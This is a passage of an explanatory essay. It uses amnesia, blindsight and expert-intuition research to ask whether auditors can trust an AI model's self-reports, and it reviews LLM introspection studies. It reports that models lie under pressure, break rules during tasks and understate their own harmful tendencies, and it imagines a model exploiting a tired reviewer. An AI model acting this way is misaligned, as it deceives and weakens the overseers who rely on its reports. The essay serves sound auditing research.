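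Nosofsky and Zaki tested this in healthy people by varying the delay between study and test to make their memories less distinct. The results closely matched those of the amnesic patients and their controls. This shows that the dissociation can arise without damage to a separate system, though it doesn't prove that amnesia works like ordinary forgetting. In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen extended the approach to several other findings that psychologists had taken as evidence of multiple systems.

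Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, used a recurrent neural network to make a similar case for letter strings. The network reads a string one letter at a time and learns to predict the next letter. How well it predicts a string can measure both the string's legality and its familiarity. They simulated amnesia by lowering the learning rate. The network can still gradually learn patterns common to many strings, but it learns little about what is specific to one string.

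Some evidence counts against explaining amnesia as slow learning in general. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* used a simpler task to estimate learning rate more directly, and its subtitle gives the finding as "Amnesics Learn Quickly". A single-system model could still fit this result if it explained amnesia in another way.

The multiple-systems and single-system views agree that failing a recognition test does not show that a patient learned nothing. For an auditor, this matters more than how many memory systems there are. On the multiple-systems view, the patient may have intact knowledge in another memory system. On the single-system view, the patient has a weak version of the same knowledge, which is still enough for classification.

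### Passing the test without any training

E.P., a man with profound amnesia, classified dot patterns almost normally but recognised them no better than chance. In *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, Palmeri and Flanery (1999) questioned whether the dot-pattern test required memory at all. They told healthy students that they had seen patterns flashed too briefly to notice, although no patterns had been shown. The students' recognition was necessarily at chance, but they classified the patterns well.

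They could do so because about half of the test patterns were variations on one prototype and the rest were random. Anyone who notices that many patterns look alike can infer that these are the category members. E.P. could have done the same using only his memory of the last few patterns.

This objection weakens the dot-pattern studies more than the grammar studies. People do not usually learn a grammar from the test alone, since the untrained groups that Rolf Reber and Perruchet collected scored close to chance on average. But some of those groups did as well as Knowlton and Squire's patients. Knowlton and Squire did not test an untrained group, so we don't know whether people could have learned anything about the grammar from their test strings alone.

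### The replies for multiple systems

Smith and Minda (2002), who defended separate systems, collected ratings of how similar pairs of dot patterns looked in *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning*. As patterns move away from the prototype, acceptance should fall gradually if people compare each new pattern with stored examples, but steeply if they compare it with the prototype itself. People's actual classifications show the steep fall, which counts against the stored-examples model. But learning during the test could also produce it, because the test patterns themselves cluster around the prototype.

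A better reply is to use a task that nobody could learn in one sitting. Squire and his colleagues gave E.P. and another man with profound amnesia, G.P., eight pairs of objects, in which the same object of each pair was always correct. Both men gradually learned to pick the correct objects over many weeks, although at the start of each session they could not describe the task or the objects. *Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows* (Franz, 2005) reports the team's conclusion that people have a "robust" capacity to learn and retain information unconsciously. Learning within a single test session cannot explain improvement over weeks, and a slightly blurred memory is an unlikely explanation because the men could not say what the task was.

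But what E.P. and G.P. had learned was rigid, and their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the format of the task. An examiner who used only the new format would have concluded that they had learned nothing. Performance measures, like questions, can miss this kind of knowledge. An auditor is more likely to find it with a test that closely resembles the situation in which the system learned.

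### Is a trained network like an amnesic patient?

A trained neural network resembles H.M. in that it keeps the changes made by its training examples but has no separate record of when or how training used them. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. The network then runs with those weights and without the examples.

Language models resemble amnesic patients only in part. They can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so their weights can hold particular items as well as general skills. Researchers could also compare H.M. with healthy people to see what a person with an intact memory would report, whereas a model that can't describe its training may never have had any means of doing so. If a model does describe its training correctly, the answer may come from documents about AI in its training data.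 In that case it isn't a memory of being trained, just as people know their date of birth without remembering being born.

Asking the transit model whether it has ever dealt with reviewers is therefore a poor test, because it would have no memory of them even if thousands of approvals and rejections had shaped its weights. Milner discovered H.M.'s skill by watching his drawings improve, and an auditor similarly has to look at the model's plans.

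Within a conversation, a language model is nearly the opposite of an amnesic patient, because its input usually still contains the exact words of earlier messages. This matters for a recent attempt to measure implicit memory in language models.

### ImplicitMemBench

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer systems have since replaced. Their 300 test items are divided equally among three kinds of learning:

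- Procedural items teach an unusual rule. In one, the model learns that a file-copying command takes the destination before the source, and after some distracting exchanges it has to copy a file.
- Conditioning items pair a cue with a bad outcome. For instance, the model makes web addresses that begin with "http" and gets security warnings. The test is whether it avoids "http" the next time someone asks for an address.
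- Priming items have the model read a vivid passage, about a volcano for example, and later invent names for a piece of software. Another model judges how much the passage influenced the names.

DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score among the models, 65.3 percent. Models did better when they had to adopt a preference (75.0 percent) than when they had to suppress a habit (17.6 percent). They learned to favour a particular folder 72 percent of the time, but stopped using jargon that confused the user only 4 percent of the time. Five doctoral students in computer science scored 100 percent on everything.

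The overall scores are hard to interpret because priming has no correct answer. The judging model rates influence from 0 to 100, and its instructions describe 45 to 60 as "strong". The models averaged between 42 and 52, so a score of about half the maximum indicates fairly strong priming. Averaging these ratings with the percentages of correct answers lowers the overall scores. Without the priming ratings, DeepSeek-R1 would score 73 percent. It is also unclear what 100 percent accuracy on priming means for a person.

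The larger problem is that the benchmark may not measure implicit memory. In the procedural items, the experimenters state the rule outright, and it is still in the conversation during the test. A model can succeed by looking back at the instruction and following it, much as a person might consult a note. Failure shows that the model did not apply the rule, perhaps because the 10 to 15 distracting exchanges misled it.

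Qin and colleagues also describe no report test. They score the model's first attempt at each task, arguing that this separates automatic behaviour from explicit recall, but a first attempt can rely on recall just as a second one can. Nobody asked the models afterwards what rule they had learned or what had gone wrong with "http". The results therefore don't show a dissociation, since models that passed and models that failed might both have been able to state the rule.

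The benchmark does usefully measure whether a model acts on earlier information without a reminder. The low score for suppressing habits suggests the opposite dissociation from the typists'. A model might correctly state that the user dislikes jargon and still use it. Testing for this would take one more question per item.

To match the amnesia studies more closely, researchers could train a model's weights on examples that follow a rule without stating it. They could then start a new conversation, so that the examples are no longer in its context, and test whether the model follows the rule and whether it can state the rule. They would also need to test the same model without the extra training, as Palmeri and Flanery did with untrained students.

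## What does blindsight show about denying what one can detect?

People with blindsight respond to things they deny seeing. Forgetting cannot explain this denial, though it may explain why an amnesic patient denies having practised a skill. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. Those with damage on one side report being blind in the opposite half of their field of view, but some can point to a light there, or tell which way it moved, if an experimenter insists that they guess.

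Many researchers take this as proof that people can use visual information without being aware of it. Others think the patients see something faint and strange, and are reluctant to call it seeing. The philosopher Ian Phillips gives the fullest defence of this view in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). Both sides rely on signal detection theory, a mathematical method for separating how well people detect something from how readily they report it.

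### Two patients

In 1973 surgeons removed part of D.B.'s right visual cortex to treat a malformation of the blood vessels, and he lost the left half of his field of view. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues' first experiments with him, published a year later. When D.B. guessed where a light had flashed, he was much more accurate pointing with a finger than moving his eyes, which landed only roughly in the right direction. He could also guess well above chance whether a shape was an X or an O and whether a line was horizontal or vertical, and he did better with larger shapes.

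More than 30 years later, Carey, Trevethan and colleagues, including Weiskrantz, tested D.B.'s pointing again in *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?* (2012). They flashed a striped patch, about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, for a tenth of a second at one of four places in his blind field. D.B. reported no experience of the patches, but his finger landed an average of 2.74 degrees from them. Five sighted men of similar age missed by an average of 2.47 degrees, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When everyone had to wait four seconds before pointing, the average errors were 2.83 degrees for D.B. and 2.85 for the others.

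The other well-known patient, G.Y., lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. In one experiment that Weiskrantz (1996) describes in *Blindsight revisited*, G.Y. had two keys for indicating which way a spot had moved and two more for reporting whether he had experienced anything at all. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience but was still good at choosing the direction.

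In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc during one of two short intervals and asked G.Y. which interval it appeared in. According to Phillips, G.Y. was right on 98 and 97 percent of trials at two places in his blind field, but reported being aware of the disc on only 65 and 62 percent. Even if all his errors fell on the trials without reported awareness, he was right on at least 92 percent of those trials.

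Patients might be detecting light that scatters into the part of the eye that still serves normal vision. Weiskrantz answers this with a test that uses the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients detected a light in the blind field around this spot but not on the spot itself, although scattered light would have helped them in both places. Small islands of visual cortex might also have survived the damage. This may be true of some patients, but G.Y. could follow a moving target throughout his blind half, and scans showed no islands that could account for this. His abilities are not typical, however. According to Weiskrantz, only a minority of people with such damage show blindsight.

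### Sensitivity and caution

Signal detection theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Activity in the observer's visual system varies from trial to trial, both when a light flashes and when the screen is blank. Suppose the evidence on blank trials follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stimulus shifts the whole curve upwards by a distance called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the observer's sensitivity. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a level called the response criterion. Rewards, instructions or a fear of false alarms can raise or lower an observer's criterion.

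An observer may have a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 2. The average stimulus then produces evidence of 1, so the observer says "yes" only when the evidence is at least one standard deviation above that average. This happens on 16 percent of stimulus trials, and on the other 84 percent the observer says that nothing was there.

Now suppose the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the observer has to say which. The observer can simply choose the interval with more evidence, so the criterion no longer matters. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because both amounts vary. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the probability of a correct choice is

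Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

The observer who denies 84 percent of stimuli therefore gets 76 percent of these choices right. Even when neither interval contains enough evidence for a "yes", the observer chooses correctly 73 percent of the time.

The table compares this cautious observer with two others.

| Observer | d′ | Criterion | "Yes" to stimuli | "Yes" to blanks | Correct forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
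| Unbiased | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| Detects nothing | 0 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 50% |

The cautious observer and the one who detects nothing say "yes" to the same proportion of stimuli. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs either forced choices or the answers on blank trials. From yes/no answers, one calculates

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the proportion of stimuli that get a "yes", the false-alarm rate is the proportion of blanks that do, and z is the inverse of Φ. For the cautious observer, this is −1 − (−2) = 1. For the observer who detects nothing, it is −1 − (−1) = 0.

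### Is G.Y. only being cautious?

If caution alone explained G.Y.'s denials, his sensitivity would be the same whether calculated from yes/no answers or from forced choices, after allowing for the factor of √2. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested this with the same stimulus in both tasks. The two measures agreed for people with normal vision, but G.Y.'s sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, later found the same gap in two monkeys with similar damage.

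A strict criterion can't produce this gap, as an invented example shows. An observer who gets 76 percent of forced choices right has a d′ of 1. If the observer also says "yes" to 2 percent of blanks, we should expect a "yes" to 16 percent of stimuli. If the actual figure is 7 percent, the yes/no answers give a d′ of only about 0.5. A stricter criterion could reduce the hits to 7 percent, but it would also reduce the false alarms to well below 2 percent, leaving the calculated d′ at 1.

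Caution is still a large part of the explanation. In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey compared G.Y.'s criteria in the yes/no and forced-choice tasks. Phillips gives G.Y.'s yes/no criterion as 1.87, on a scale where an unbiased observer scores 0 and the cautious observer in the table would score 1.5. His forced-choice criterion was close to 0. With moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so the gap in sensitivity appeared only with static targets.

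Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that G.Y.'s criterion for static targets might be unstable. If a criterion wanders from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, the sensitivity calculated from yes/no answers falls to

d′/√(1 + s²).

Forced choices are unaffected because they don't depend on the criterion. In the invented example, s would have to be about 1.7 to reduce d′ from 1 to 0.5, so the criterion would have to vary more than the evidence does. Azzopardi and Cowey found some support for this idea in the way G.Y.'s answers depended on his previous ones.

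The 1997 result therefore rules out a fixed criterion but not an unstable one. *The nature of blindsight*, a review of the competing theories, describes the gap as a sign that some information is available for discrimination but not for detection. An unstable criterion could also produce the gap, even if both tasks used the same information.

### Phillips's case for faint sight

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight have conscious vision, but that it is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that they set a very strict criterion for reporting it. If he is right, patients should report more when they are asked a different question. In 2001 Stoerig and Barth flashed white spots in G.Y.'s blind field and told him to press a key when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it. When they told him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded across large areas of the same field.

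Changing the available answers had a similar effect on another patient, known as S.L. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) first asked her whether she had seen a stimulus or guessed. In another experiment, they had her rate her experience on a four-level scale from none to clear. Phillips reports that her "guesses" corresponded to weak experience as well as to none, and that she did no better than chance when she reported no experience.

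When the stimuli were easy to tell apart, S.L.'s d′ on trials with weak experience was about 2.5 for line orientation and 1.8 for colour. She reported no experience on at least 94 percent of blank trials in both tasks, so she was not simply choosing "weak" every time.

In *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), Zeki and ffytche also found a correlation between how well G.Y. discriminated stimuli and how often he reported being aware of them. In most blocks of trials on the direction of movement, he either reported some awareness and did better than chance or reported none and did no better than chance. But in a few blocks he reported no awareness and still scored well. Phillips thinks G.Y. may have been bored or trying to meet the experimenters' expectations in these blocks.

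Phillips also explains why someone might be conscious of a stimulus and deny seeing it. In an experiment by Alexander and Cowey, G.Y. told red from blue on 92 percent of trials, but on only 48 percent when he closed his eyes and opened them after the colour had appeared. They concluded that he was detecting sudden events, some more striking than others, rather than colours. G.Y. once compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Someone with this kind of experience could reasonably say they see nothing. G.Y. had also thought of himself as half blind since childhood, and he knew scientists were interested in him because he could respond to things without seeing them.

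### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), accept that G.Y. is aware of some stimuli, and that it may be hard to prove a complete absence of awareness in any case. They think the best evidence for blindsight comes from static or slow-moving, low-contrast stimuli. They see no reason to prefer a theory because it fits most trials, since a theory of blindsight has to explain the rare exceptions.

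They rely heavily on a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed G.Y. weaker stimuli in the sighted half of his visual field so that he discriminated equally well in both halves. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials in the sighted half and 3 percent in the blind half. Tiredness or a cautious personality cannot explain the difference, because the same man gave both sets of answers in the same experiment.

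Phillips responds that equal performance does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind person can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, without seeing the colour that others see. Similarly, G.Y. may have succeeded in his blind half through odd experiences to which he applied a stricter criterion. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can identify another difference in what the two kinds of experience enable G.Y. to do.

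They also object that a vague experience would not be enough, because awareness that something happened doesn't tell a person whether it moved left or right. They suggest that G.Y. may have learned to notice side effects of the stimulus, such as his own eye movements, and that this could account for his answers when Stoerig and Barth asked about awareness. They note that S.L. performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness on more than half of the trials. This is consistent with Phillips's observation that she succeeded only when she reported some experience, but it suggests that her experience often lacked the information she needed, which makes it a less convincing explanation of her successes.

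A more basic disagreement concerns what a criterion is. Michel and Lau suggest that people may have a perceptual criterion as well as a response criterion. The perceptual criterion is the amount of activity in the visual system needed for an experience to occur at all. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people do not then have faint experiences of elephants. Illusions provide some evidence for this. Two beeps can make a single flash look like two, and when researchers analyse people's answers, they find a change in the criterion, even though what people see has probably changed too.

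If Michel and Lau are right, G.Y.'s strict criterion could mean that he rarely has a visual experience rather than that he has one and denies it. Phillips prefers to assume a single criterion because it is simpler and because changing a question's wording seems more likely to affect what people say than what they see. Hits and false alarms cannot show which view is right, since either kind of criterion could produce the same numbers.

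Neither side has a well-supported explanation of why G.Y.'s criterion would be unstable only for static targets. Phillips suggests that people need past experience to keep a criterion steady, and that G.Y. lacks it because he doesn't use his blind field in everyday life. Michel and Lau reply that his criterion should then be unstable for moving targets too. He might use his blind field to notice movement, but they know of no evidence that he does. They suggest instead that a criterion is hard to keep steady without a conscious experience to anchor it. This would explain the instability only if G.Y. has no such experience of static targets.

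### What a "no" measures

Phillips and his critics agree that G.Y. can use information about stimuli he says he does not see, which is the point that matters to an auditor. A yes/no question about knowledge measures sensitivity and criterion together, so a "no" may reflect low sensitivity or a conservative criterion. Philosophers and psychologists call this the "problem of the criterion", a phrase used in a debate between Phillips and Block.

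If someone says "no" every time, repeating the question cannot show whether they know nothing or have set a criterion that no evidence ever reaches. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ is undefined. The questioner first has to get some "yes" answers, perhaps by offering a graded scale or by asking about awareness instead of sight. The questioner also has to include questions to which "yes" would be wrong, which serve the same purpose as blank trials. Otherwise, a subject who has become more willing to say "yes" will look like one who knows more.

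Forced choice avoids most of the difficulty, at least with people, but an auditor has to know which alternatives to offer. G.Y. could choose between two directions of movement because the experimenters had already decided to test movement.

Observing subjects' spontaneous behaviour may not help either. Some researchers have argued that patients with blindsight must lack awareness because they never reach for a glass of water in the blind field, even when thirsty. Phillips doubts that any of these patients could recognise a glass there, but he also points out that people reach for a glass only if they think one is present. Voluntary action depends on a criterion just as speech does, so a performance measure based on voluntary action can miss information that a forced choice would reveal.

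## Can experts explain their own judgements?

Chicken sexing is the stock example of expert knowledge that nobody can put into words. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when they look almost identical. An experienced sexer looks under the tail for less than half a second and can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 percent accuracy. In the usual story, sexers can't say how they do it, and apprentices learn only by guessing while a master corrects them.

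Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested this story in 1987. They showed people with no experience 18 photographs of the relevant part of the chick, including some rare and difficult cases, and the novices did only slightly better than chance. Biederman and Shiffrar then told them where to find one small structure and to check whether it was convex or flat. On a second attempt, the novices did about as well as a sample of professional sexers. They also began to find the same photographs difficult as the experts did, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

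A sentence or two can therefore explain an important part of the skill, whether or not sexers would have offered that explanation. The novices could not have done the job, since they had no practice in handling live chicks at speed. The matching errors suggest, but don't prove, that experts rely on the same structure.

### The sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported a skill that looked harder to put into words in 1984. Their volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ each week. The computer calculated the output as

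output = 2 × workers − last week's output + noise,

with workers in hundreds, output in thousands of tons, and noise of −1, 0 or 1. The target was 9,000 tons. Always employing 900 workers does not work. If last week's output was 6, the next is 18 − 6 = 12, then 18 − 12 = 6, and so on, apart from the noise.

Volunteers got better at running a simulated factory with practice, but no better at answering written questions about how it would respond. Spoken instruction on how to run it improved their answers but not their control. Berry and Broadbent concluded that the two tests drew on different knowledge.

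Later experiments suggested that the questionnaire had missed much of what people knew. In 1989 Stanley and colleagues asked practised volunteers to explain the task to a partner. The advice helped the partners, although the volunteers usually became good at the task some time before they could give useful advice. In 1995 Buchner, Funke and Berry pointed out that someone who controls the factory well keeps it near the target and so sees few other situations. A questionnaire about those situations tests knowledge that good controllers had little chance to acquire and did not need. Dienes and Fahey found in the same year that people did best in situations they had already met, as if they remembered what had worked before. People who rely on such memories have no general rule to report, but they might still be able to say what they would do in a particular case.

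### Comparing stated weights with actual ones

Policy capturing is a method for finding out what a person's judgements depend on without asking them. Researchers record a series of the person's decisions and fit a model that gives each feature of the cases a weight. They can then compare these weights with the ones the person claims to use.

Suppose a reviewer scores four transit plans out of 100. Each plan is good or poor on cost, travel time and the tidiness of its map.

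| Cost | Travel time | Map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | 90 |
| Good | Poor | Poor | 50 |
| Poor | Good | Poor | 20 |
| Poor | Poor | Good | 40 |

Plans with a good cost average 70 points and plans with a poor cost average 30, a difference of 40 points. The same calculation gives 10 points for travel time and 30 for the map. As shares of the total, the weights are 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. If the reviewer claims to give cost 50 percent, travel time 40 and the map 10, the claim is right about cost but greatly understates the effect of a tidy map. Across the three features, the claimed and fitted weights correlate at only 0.05.

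Real studies need many more cases, because people are inconsistent. The features also have to vary separately. If cheap plans always had tidy maps, no calculation could show whether the reviewer cared about the cost or the maps.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, applied the method to ordinary choices. Each volunteer made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The reported weights and the weights fitted to the volunteers' choices correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

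People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. The shortcuts they reported, such as considering only the most important attribute, were only weakly related to those the fitted models detected. Only 40 percent had weighed all the attributes together, though most studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone did. In those studies, people's reports may have seemed inaccurate because the fitted model was wrong.

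Fitted weights show what an expert relies on, but not whether the expert is right to rely on it. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have practised for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

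An expert can meet both conditions without being able to explain their judgements. The transit model could meet them if reviewers' tastes were consistent and its training included thousands of their approvals and rejections. It would then have good intuitions about reviewers, regardless of what it wrote when an auditor asked about those intuitions.

### Asking an outsider the same question

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour without direct access to its causes. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

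To find out where people's wrong explanations of their own behaviour come from, Nisbett and Wilson used an observer control, in which outsiders answer the same questions about the subjects. In one experiment, volunteers memorised word pairs, some of which made a particular answer to a later question more likely. For example, people who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. The volunteers judged which pairs had influenced them, and outsiders guessed which pairs would influence people. The two groups largely agreed, but neither group's answers matched the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories about what influences people.

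But both groups did badly, so we can conclude little from the result about cases where people explain themselves correctly. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller also objected in 1978 that subjects in such experiments usually experience only one condition. A person who has learned the word pair "ocean–moon" cannot observe which detergent they would have named without it.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave a more general reply in 1980. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, either immediately afterwards or while they work, as when someone thinks aloud during mental arithmetic. But when people are asked why they did something, they may never have attended to the cause, and then they can only infer an answer. This would explain the shoppers' mistakes without implying that all reports are guesses. It also suggests why experts may explain less than beginners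 do, since an expert may simply recognise an answer that a beginner has to work out by keeping each step in mind.

Morris and colleagues added an observer control to their study of homes and films. They showed each observer all the choices one person had made and paid the observer for estimating that person's weights accurately. The people who had made the choices still estimated their own weights more accurately than the observers did. This suggests they had some information that the observers could not infer from the choices, at least for decisions that people make slowly enough to notice what they are considering.

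### Can a language model predict itself?

Researchers can train one language model to predict another's behaviour as an outside observer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) first trained models to predict properties of their own answers without giving the answers first. A model might have to say whether the number it would add to a sequence was odd or even, or what the second letter of its reply would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour and tested how well both predicted the first model's answers to new kinds of prompts.

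After this training, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. The figures were 49.4 percent for GPT-4o predicting itself and 36.6 percent for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain the gap. A shortage of examples does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

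Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then extract the property it needs. This would fit their finding that models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. If so, a model could predict its answer without knowing anything about the reasons for it. The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on a more practical question, whether Llama would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5 percent.

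A model might also outperform an outside model at predicting its own behaviour simply because the two models are too different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which tests whether models know their own grammatical judgements, notes that differences in training could give a model this advantage without introspection. Supporting this objection, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a finding by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, but have no further advantage in predicting themselves. The best outside model for the comparison would therefore be one closely related to the subject, rather than one from another company.

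*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the comparison with questions about whether changing the prompt would change a model's answer. It trains two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about themselves and about each other. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the subject. Larger models might outperform outsiders, since the weakest model in Binder's experiments, GPT-3.5, did so by less than one percentage point.

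### Can a model state its own weights?

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used policy capturing to test whether models can report what drives their choices. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights for five attributes of something, such as a home or a refrigerator. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, using examples that never mentioned the weights. After training, they fitted weights to each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

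The stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense about homes and refrigerators cannot explain this result, because the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, gave answers that correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' accuracy about preferences the researchers had not given them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

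These models learned from choices and could then state the reasons for them as numerical weights, which the typists and Reber's volunteers mostly could not do. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on a character's choices may also have taught the models to describe that character correctly. The comparison with the original models does not rule this out, because those models had no information about the characters. Someone who had seen the choices could have estimated the weights directly. A model's report is therefore most useful, but also hardest to check, when an auditor cannot observe enough choices to estimate the weights.

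An August 2026 forum post complained that experiments on machine introspection had dropped Nisbett and Wilson's observer control. The post surveyed only posts under one tag on the forum, and it promotes a set of planned tests that its writers disclosed as their own. The complaint does not apply to the wider literature, since Binder and colleagues tested a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, and Plunkett and colleagues tested models that had not seen the choices.

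### Is a model's description about that model?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied observer controls to behaviour that matters more to an auditor, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task. They tested nine models, three of them in two versions, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one of the nine evaluations, a model had to predict how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects. The table shows how well different predictions tracked the models' actual behaviour across the evaluations.

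| Who made the prediction, and from what | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model acting as analyst, from the same results | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
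| Other models about themselves, averaged, from the same questions | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself did not. The last figure slightly overstates how well the outsiders did, because averaging several answers reduces noise. But when Blandfort and Pawar compared single models, each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Using larger models made no clear difference.

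A result like this would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since a correct description of one would fit them all. On tests of academic ability, only about 4 percent of the measurable variation was specific to a model. On the tests of rule-breaking, the figure was up to 97 percent, so a correct description of one model could be wrong for another. On those tests, models predicted themselves better than they predicted AI agents in general, but the average of other models' reports predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own report, or better.

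Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general changed their answers in one way, lowering the rates of harmful behaviour they predicted by 15 percentage points on average. An auditor who asks the transit model whether it would exploit a tired reviewer may therefore get a description of a typical AI system with the faults understated.

A model that detects something about its own state may still misidentify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) altered a network's internal activity to add a concept, such as bread, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B said yes on 54 percent of the trials with coherent answers, and on none of 30 trials without an injection. But it often named the wrong concept, and 75 percent of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and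 Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who notice an effect and make up its cause. The yes answers are also uncertain evidence of detection, because in one of the settings the researchers trusted most, the altered model claimed 29 percent of the time to feel that it had hands.

### What do written rules leave out?

An outsider can sometimes describe an expert's skill more usefully than the expert does. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child made a mathematics mistake, along with replies from a novice tutor and an expert. GPT-4o wrote a guide to what the experts seemed to be doing. Other researchers had already written a three-step guide by interviewing four expert tutors. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics used one of the two guides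 to reply to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o's guide reduced the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the interview guide did.

Most of this gain was in how caring the replies seemed, and the difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's guide included instructions for tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. The interview guide mentioned encouragement only in a long list of options. As with the chicks, the missing advice was easy to put into words once someone had identified it. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and in another test it rated the replies it had written using its own guide above the experts' replies. The scores may therefore depend more on a warm tone than on good tutoring.

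Some of what people learn from examples may not fit into a guide at all. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much is lost by writing preferences down. They collected 317 million judgements of texts, such as votes for jokes, decisions to accept scientific papers and prizes for fiction. Language models searched these for criteria that could be written as instructions or computer programs, and the researchers used the criteria to predict which texts people had preferred. They also trained a model directly on the texts and preferences. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer, so guessing gives 0.5. If the criteria score A and the trained model scores F, the share of the preference that the criteria capture is

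(A − 0.5) / (F − 0.5).

With scores of 0.65 and 0.75, for instance, the criteria would capture 60 percent.

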